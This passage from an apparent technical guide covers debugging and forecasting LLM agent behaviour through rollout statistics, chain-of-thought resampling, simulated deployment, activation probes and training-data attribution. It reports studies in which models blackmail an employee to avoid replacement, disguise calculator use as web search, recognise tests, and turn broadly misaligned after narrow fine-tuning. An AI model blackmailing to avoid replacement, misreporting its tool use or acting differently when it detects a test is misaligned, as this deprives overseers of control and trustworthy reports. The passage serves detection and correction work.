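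Some actions can't be undone by restoring a snapshot. If the loan agent has emailed the applicant, the message stays sent, and a careless replay would send it again. AGDebugger also restores web pages only approximately. It saves the address and scroll position but not the state of the page's scripts, and relies on the agent to look at the page again before continuing.

Developers can avoid repeating real actions by replacing the agent's tools with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes customer service agents whose tools returned made-up responses in the correct format whenever a real call would have changed something. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But this kind of test can't reveal a fault in the systems behind the tools. If the bank's real loan register times out only when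 it is busy, an imitation that always responds will never trigger the loan agent's mistake.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the bank restores the run just after the time-out and samples 50 rollouts. The agent makes up an amount in 15 of them, or 30%. The true rate could easily be higher or lower, and a Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

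Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of rollouts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 50, the interval runs from 19% to 44%.

Many people use the simpler formula p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly for small samples and rare events. For one failure in 50 rollouts, it gives a range from −2% to 6%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with samples of 100, the simple intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

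The developer then changes only the error message, which now says that the fault is temporary, and the agent makes up an amount in 5 of 50 new rollouts. The interval for this rate is 4% to 21%, which overlaps slightly with the earlier one, but the change could still have had an effect. An interval for the difference between the rates, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 4 to 35 percentage points. The new message therefore probably helps, but the bank can't yet tell how much.

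After a few more fixes, the agent might make up no amounts in 300 rollouts. The bank still can't conclude that it never will. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean rollouts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so a rate of nearly 1% remains compatible with the result. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean rollouts. At 1%, an agent that met this time-out 1,000 times a day would still make up about ten amounts daily. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean rollouts.

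These intervals cover only the randomness in what the agent does from one starting point. Three hundred rollouts of one application show little about how the agent would treat 300 different applicants, so once the bank understands this case, it should run rollouts on many applications. If it tests every step of a 40-step run at 95% confidence, it should expect about two steps to appear to matter by chance alone.

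### Branching inside the chain of thought

The same approach works within a model's written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four open models in a fictional scenario where an AI system can blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They then sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence to see how the outcome changed when the model wrote something else at that point.

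Models often repeated a deleted idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and compared the outcomes with and without it:

importance = Σₓ p(x without the idea) · ln[p(x without the idea) / p(x with the idea)]

The sum covers every outcome x, and the result is 0 if the idea makes no difference. For example, removing the line about parental leave reduced the bank's refusals from 83% to 64%, which would give 0.10. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who only read the reasoning would probably have picked self-preservation as the motive.

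Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from another chain of thought usually had little effect on blackmail. When the researchers resampled until the model produced a sentence with the required meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. The hand-written sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier reasoning. A live edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the edited step didn't matter, and a good debugger would let developers choose from several versions written by the model.

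Another of their experiments could help the bank trace an influence that the model never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, extending the copied part by one sentence each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual because the hint had slightly biased many choices along the way.

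The bank could copy the model's reasoning about the original application into a run on the version without the line about parental leave. If refusals rose gradually with each copied sentence, that line would be biasing the reasoning throughout, and correcting one sentence wouldn't remove the bias.

### Simulating a release

Developers can also use branching to forecast how a new model will behave once it is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated auditor looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

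OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a misbehaviour were 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

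OpenAI's usual tests reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The Wilson intervals are wide (67–99% and 29–77%) because there were so few cases. The researchers made most of these forecasts after the fact. They fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and they had still improved the method after that model's release.

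For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these substantial changes, although nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them.

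The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

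In a retrospective test, the automated auditor also found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period, so the test doesn't show how many others the auditor would catch. OpenAI puts the method's detection limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it is likely to miss rarer failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

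People outside OpenAI can try a less accurate version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The bank would do better to replay its own past applications, because OpenAI's study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

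### When a replay looks artificial

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this risk by asking GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These results strongly support replaying real conversations, though newer models may detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

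Agents are harder to fool because their tools must also respond convincingly. In a test based on 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents, GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A judge based on the same model as the simulator may miss the same flaws. However, GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated replays of its own runs as it had in the real ones, which is further evidence that the simulation was realistic.

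The original run helps the imitator most when the new model makes similar tool calls. If the new model takes a very different path, the imitator has to invent more of the responses, which makes the simulation less reliable for behavior that the previous model didn't show.

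## Reading signs of what the model will say or do next

Rollouts show how often an agent makes up an amount, but by the time 50 of them have finished, the agent in the live run has already written its number. A probe is faster because it needs only one small calculation on activations the model has already computed. If those activations indicate that the agent is about to invent an amount, a tool could pause the run before the agent writes it.

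Such signs exist, and some are strong. What they mean is harder to establish.

### Correlation, cause and plan

Suppose a probe predicts "decline" 200 tokens before the bank's model writes it. A developer could draw any of three conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The activation correlates with the later output | Correct predictions on new prompts, better than cheap signals allow | Raising an alarm |
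| The activation causes the later output | Changing the activation changes the output many tokens later | Preventing the output |
| The model is following a plan | The same change also alters the words in between, so that they lead up to the new ending | Explaining why the model wrote those words |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why predicting a model's future tokens with a probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. They set two conditions for planning. A representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activation at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing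 that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict definition of planning, under which a model plans if information about later text can be read from its activations before it generates that text. Two papers with the same measurements can therefore reach different conclusions about whether models plan.

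### How far ahead the signs reach

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested what information a single activation contains about the tokens after the next one. They took the activation at the end of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", put it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, would continue with "New York". With a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered the token after next about 48% of the time. The test supplied the token in between, such as "New" before "York", but a baseline that predicted from that token alone was right only 20% of the time.

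Accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the method would probably do worse on ordinary text.

Later work found signs of text somewhat further ahead. Pochinkov and colleagues found that activations at paragraph breaks in small models held information equivalent to at least five tokens of the coming text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead these signs reach depends on the task. The link between early computation and later output faded quickly when models produced text from a formal grammar, but lasted longer when they had to find a path through a network.

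When a model reasons in writing, a probe can sometimes predict its answer only just before the model reaches it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, which the model did by counting through the list in its chain of thought. After the second-to-last digit, the probe's estimate of the right answer was about 51%, which is roughly chance. After the last digit, it was 97%. The whole list was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have represented the answer much earlier, but the probe found no sign of it.

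On questions of general knowledge and common sense, the probes did find a rough version of the answer within the first few tokens. On almost every task, however, these early answers were right less often than the ones the model gave when it had to answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that they reflect a vague impression of the question rather than a worked-out solution.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict how long the reasoning would be, but found the predictions unreliable on most tasks. The two clear exceptions were tasks where a longer input leads to longer reasoning, so the probe may only have been detecting the length of the input. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which activations at the prompt predicted the length of a response, the number of reasoning steps and the choices of characters in a story.

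### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Larger models sometimes continue to reason long after a probe can detect their answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Probes on single tokens performed near chance because no single token reliably holds the answer, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine the tokens so far.

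On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, this probe could often predict the final answer almost from the start, well before a second model could predict it from the written reasoning. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to one option as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved roughly in step with the text.

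A team can get a similar forecast without training a probe by cutting the model's reasoning off partway and asking for its answer. Boppana and colleagues tried this at various points, and on MMLU it predicted the final answer far earlier than reading the text did, as the probe had. Each point tested takes extra computation, so the method suits an investigation better than live monitoring.

An answer probe may be detecting the candidate a model is about to name rather than the answer it will eventually give. When a model is about to write a candidate's name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name, whether or not it will choose that candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training one probe for the candidate named next and another for the final answer, both on the same activations. They used logic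 puzzles with several candidates and looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong one. The probe for the next candidate identified it 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model's concluding statement of the answer. It reached 39% four tokens before the statement and 86% one token before. This rise may only reflect the model preparing to write a word, although it could look like a decision forming.

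Han and colleagues also swapped activations between two such positions. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This exploratory test suggests that the activations controlled which candidate the model named next but had little influence on its final answer.

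Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result on MMLU. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe by only 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points ahead of its baseline. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. A tool that forecasts answers should therefore run both probes and show their results side by side.

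### Rhymes as a test of planning

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test because the first line limits which words can end the second. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them and added features for another word, Claude ended the line with that word and changed the words leading up to it. This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

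Repeating the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gave weaker evidence of a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" ended the line about equally often, although neither rhymes with "grab it". One line ended "like a ferocious mouse", which makes sense, but another ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit changed the later word, so the activation at the line break had a causal effect, but the edit didn't reliably make Claude build a line towards the new word. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been degraded by the reconstruction.

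Tests on open models show that a probe can predict a model's later output from an activation that does not cause it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and it did so better in larger models. A developer using only a probe would therefore have reported a rhyme plan in every family. But patching the activation there affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to use the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer.

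*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found that changing the line break had no effect on the rhyme in the open models it tested. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a fairly simple version of the test that a team could run on its own model. The team steers a single early token, such as the line break or a question mark, and checks whether the rhyme or the answer changes several tokens later.

Hanna and Ameisen studied a much shorter distance, a single word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by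 five made it much more likely in examples the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

When writing couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it. The causal evidence for planning is therefore good over a word or two but patchy over a line of verse. None of these experiments tested plans that span several steps of an agent's run. Planning ability grew with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, and their largest model is far smaller than those in current products, so the negative results may not apply to larger models.

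### Stored for later, or useful now

Even a sign that predicts later text well may exist for some reason other than preparing that text. When the bank's model reads about parental leave, it may represent a fall in income because that helps it predict the next words of the application. If the same information later contributes to "decline", a probe will find an early sign of the refusal, even though the model wasn't preparing to refuse.

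Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this explanation breadcrumbs. Their name for the alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useless now because it will help later. They separate the two by splitting the training signal:

training signal = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁… ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The first sum rewards computation that helps with the immediate prediction. The second rewards computation at one position that reduces errors at later ones, which trains the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the second sum and compared them with normal ones.

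The first test used an artificial task that a small model can hardly solve without preparing numbers in advance. Normal models had an error of at most 0.1, while myopic ones had errors of about 1 to 1.3, close to the 1.26 from always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary text, the difference was small. A normal GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 and a myopic one 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. But the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

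Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position will also appear at others where it has no use. They then tested Gemma 2 2B by removing one SAE feature at a time at a single token and calculating

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

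A feature with a high Q matters mostly for later text, so if pre-caching explained why future tokens are readable, a predictor of those tokens should rely on high-Q features. Rofin and colleagues trained such predictors for up to five tokens ahead and found that the predictors relied more on low-Q features, which the researchers call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This evidence comes from one small model and a short range, and features with very high or very low Q were more often about code and other formal text. Coding agents may therefore do more pre-caching than this average suggests.

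The distinction hardly matters for an alarm, since a breadcrumb can predict a refusal as well as a plan can. But a successful probe doesn't support the conclusion that "the model was planning to decline from the second paragraph," which is a claim about the model's aims.

### Why the Jacobian lens is not a forecast

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the words listed by the Jacobian lens as those an activation is disposed to make the model say on average, across many contexts. The lists may look like predictions because the lens takes later positions into account, but the averaging that makes the lens readable also removes information needed to forecast what the model will say.

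Averaging removes information about timing. Suppose one activation raises the score of "refund" by 10 at one of the next ten tokens and has no effect at the other nine, while another raises it by 1 at all ten. Both average 1, but "refund" is much more likely to appear in the first case. Averaging also hides how the model will use the concept in this prompt. The lens's percentages compare words with one another, so a word with 20% in the lens doesn't have a 20% chance of appearing.

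This is why "consciousness" could rank high while Claude was only counting to five. If "fraud" appears while the bank's model reads an application, the concept is available to the model at that point. To estimate how often the model goes on to accuse the applicant, the developer needs a probe trained on what the model wrote, or a set of rollouts.

### What a forecast should show

A useful display gives an event, a probability and a horizon, for example "30% chance that the agent enters an amount no tool returned, within this step". A display that shows only "Deception: 0.8" gives none of these in a checkable form.

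Sampling limits how accurate the forecast can be. If the bank's model declines an application in 83 of 100 rollouts, the best possible forecast before it starts reasoning is an 83% chance that it declines. A probe that shows 99% at that point is overconfident, even if the model then declines.

New input limits forecasting further. At the start of a run, the activations can't show whether the loan register will time out. If it times out in 1 run in 300, and the agent then makes up an amount 30% of the time, the right forecast for a made-up amount is 0.1% at the start and 30% just after the time-out. The inspection tool should therefore update its forecast after every tool result, and mark any forecast that extends past the next result as depending on that result.

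Developers also need to know whether the probabilities are calibrated. Among all the cases where the tool shows 80%, the event should follow in about 80%. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B when a probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right. For a model that is right 85% of the time, always forecasting 85% would score 0.1275 without using any activations.

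A probe should also beat other easily computed signals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted early in the reasoning whether the answer would be correct. It found that, across questions, hidden states added little beyond answer length, token confidence and question difficulty, but they did help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

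A team can act on a probe's predictions when the probe is well calibrated. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as their probe's confidence reached 95%. This cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes labelling training examples by what the model actually did, instead of taking labels from an existing dataset. It also describes a probe whose score at each token uses only information up to that token. A probe that used later tokens would do very well in tests but fail in live use, where those tokens have not yet been generated.

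Many teams also train probes on equal numbers of cases with and without the event. A score of 90% from such a probe means odds of 9 to 1. If the event occurs in 1 run in 1,000, the odds fall to 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The tool has to make this correction before it displays the score.

### When the predicted act is rare

Suppose the bank's probe reads the activations just before the agent enters the applicant's existing repayments, and raises an alarm if the amount seems invented. It catches 90% of invented amounts and raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine ones. If r is the rate of invented amounts, s the share of them the probe catches and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

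s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

When r is 1 in 1,000, this is only 4%. Among 100,000 runs, 100 contain an invented amount and the probe catches 90 of them, but it also raises 1,998 false alarms. The table compares this with some alternatives, using assumed figures for all of them.

| Where the probe runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, 2% false-alarm rate | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |
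| Every run, stricter threshold with a 0.05% rate | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| Only after a time-out, 2% rate | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| Only after a time-out, 20% rate | 90 | 10 | 47 | 66% |

A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses 40 invented amounts instead of 10. Its false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. The bank would need about 6,000 genuine cases without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.05%.

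Running the probe only after a time-out helps far more, because the agent invents an amount in 30% of those runs. The agent program already detects failed lookups, so this filter needs no access to activations. The bank shouldn't assume that the 2% rate still holds, though, because an agent that has just received an error message and is correctly about to try again may get a probe score similar to that of one about to invent a number. The last row therefore assumes a rate of 20%, and the bank would have to measure the real rate on runs with time-outs.

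The best setting depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only makes the agent program repeat the lookup, 1,998 false alarms in 100,000 runs cost the bank very little. If a loan officer has to spend ten minutes checking each one, that takes 333 hours.

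## Linking behaviour to training, past and planned

An alarm can stop the bank's agent from entering an invented amount, but the next run uses the same weights and so has the same tendency. To explain that tendency fully, a developer often has to find out when in training the model acquired it and from which examples. Similar methods can help a developer forecast how the next version will behave before training it.

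Training usually runs in stages, starting with pretraining on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a grader scores them. If developers save a checkpoint after each stage, they can test which one first shows a given behaviour.

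### Comparing two checkpoints

The simplest way to compare checkpoints uses only their outputs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. After SFT, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. After DPO, it complied with such requests much more often. Without the word limit, both checkpoints refused. The fault therefore entered during preference training, so a developer looking for its source does not need to search the earlier data.

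To see what changed inside the model, the developer runs both checkpoints on the same text and subtracts their activations at the same layer and position:

difference = average of (h_later − h_earlier)

This works because a later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights, so its directions mostly keep their meaning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints, still steered the finished model. The method wouldn't work for two unrelated models, because the 17th number in one model's activation doesn't correspond to the 17th in the other's. The developer can interpret the difference between checkpoints with a logit lens, an SAE or steering.

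### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used such a comparison to study why training a model on bad data about one subject can make it misbehave on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked for a quick way to make money, the resulting model might suggest selling counterfeit goods.

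1. The researchers ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased.
3. They steered with each of the top 1,000 to see which ones caused misbehaviour in the original model and suppressed it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. They read the texts that activated the strongest features.

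The most effective feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". It ranked only tenth by increase in activity, so picking it out required the steering step. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every well-behaved one.

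The toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misbehaviour appeared once about 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for computer code. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the test. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already made misaligned models. For a new kind of fault, a developer would have to look through a long list of features. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, a list a person could read in an afternoon.

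Features that become less active matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features at the bottom of the ranking, whose activity had fallen most. The one with the largest drop is normally active at the start of every assistant answer. Restoring it brought misbehaviour below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent.

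*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona explanation. It used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the average of the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to questions closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The study found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models, but it doesn't refute the steering results, because a feature can control behaviour in one model without being a universal cause. A team can calculate the distance measure before fine-tuning and without an SAE.

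### A fine-tuning subject read from random text

The Activation Difference Lens needs no test questions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They read these averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model produces. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the averages.

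One model had developed a preference for cats after training on data that contained only lists of numbers. Even so, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten tokens for the difference. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. If a contractor fine-tuned a model for the bank, the bank could use the lens to check whether the training had covered anything besides loans.

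The traces are so clear because every training example has something in common. A model that represents cake baking all the time makes better predictions on a dataset that is entirely about cakes. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference direction, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of three models. When they added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence about a normal update to a commercial assistant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that planted habits were often harder to read after more realistic training.

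### Why Claude answered in Russian

An internal reading can also suggest what kind of faulty data to look for. The early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian sometimes also switched to other languages, such as Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each involving a different language, and counted how often the NLA explanations mentioned any language.

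In every case, the explanations named the language of the coming answer long before Claude began writing it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't mentioning languages at random. Claude seemed to have concluded that the user was really a native speaker of, say, Russian. This idea often appeared before anything in the prompt could reasonably have suggested it.

This persistence pointed to a mistake in the data. Suppose someone translates a Russian conversation into English for SFT but translates only the user's messages. The model then has to learn to answer an English message in Russian. It can predict the right language only from faint signs in the translation, and Claude seemed to be looking for those signs. The researchers searched the training data and found examples with English prompts and untranslated answers.

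Without the hypothesis, a developer might have looked for too much Russian text, or for instructions about languages, and found nothing wrong. The explanation is convincing because the predicted fault matches the actual one. The most direct way to test such an explanation is to remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Finding text that a feature responds to is weaker evidence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced persona features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

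### Tracing a behaviour through the whole dataset

When nobody has a hypothesis, the developer can score every training example. For the OLMo fault, Goodfire calculated two vectors from the SFT checkpoint's activations:

b = average for the DPO model's answers − average for the SFT model's answers

d = average for the chosen answer − average for the rejected answer

The vector b describes the change in behaviour, and d describes what one preference pair rewards. The pairs whose d is closest in direction to b are the most likely causes of the change. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were clearly faulty, because the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

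Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the top pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out data from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 in computing.

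Influence functions approach the problem through the weights. They estimate how much a behaviour φ would change if training gave example m slightly more weight:

influence of m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights, ∇ℓₘ is the gradient of the prediction error on the example, and H describes how the gradient of the total error changes as the weights change. H is too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

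In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates by retraining OLMo 3 7B twelve times on each version of the data. All 5,900 examples contained bad career advice, and training on them gave a misalignment rate of 45%.

| What the researchers removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
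| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, ranked by estimated influence, the misalignment rate generally rose with influence, including in the middle of the ranking. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower. The estimates worked best on the model that had produced them, so a team can't simply reuse a list of harmful examples from another model.

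Many of a model's ordinary habits don't seem to come from a small set of training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used probes, influence estimates and a language model as judge to score 25,000 SFT examples for seven behaviours of OLMo 3. For most behaviours, removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples reduced the behaviour no more than removing a random 10%. The assistant told users that their feelings were valid in fewer than 0.2% of the examples, yet the model retrained on filtered data said this as often as before. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same behaviours, but not refusal, the only one that filtering clearly reduced.

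Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had a typical assistant's habits and that SFT only brought them out together. They used a shortened form of training, so full-scale SFT may have different effects. If the bank's model learned to mark down parental leave from a batch of biased loan decisions, filtering should help. If it picked up the attitude from millions of web pages, the bank will probably have to train against it with new examples.

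### Scoring a dataset before training

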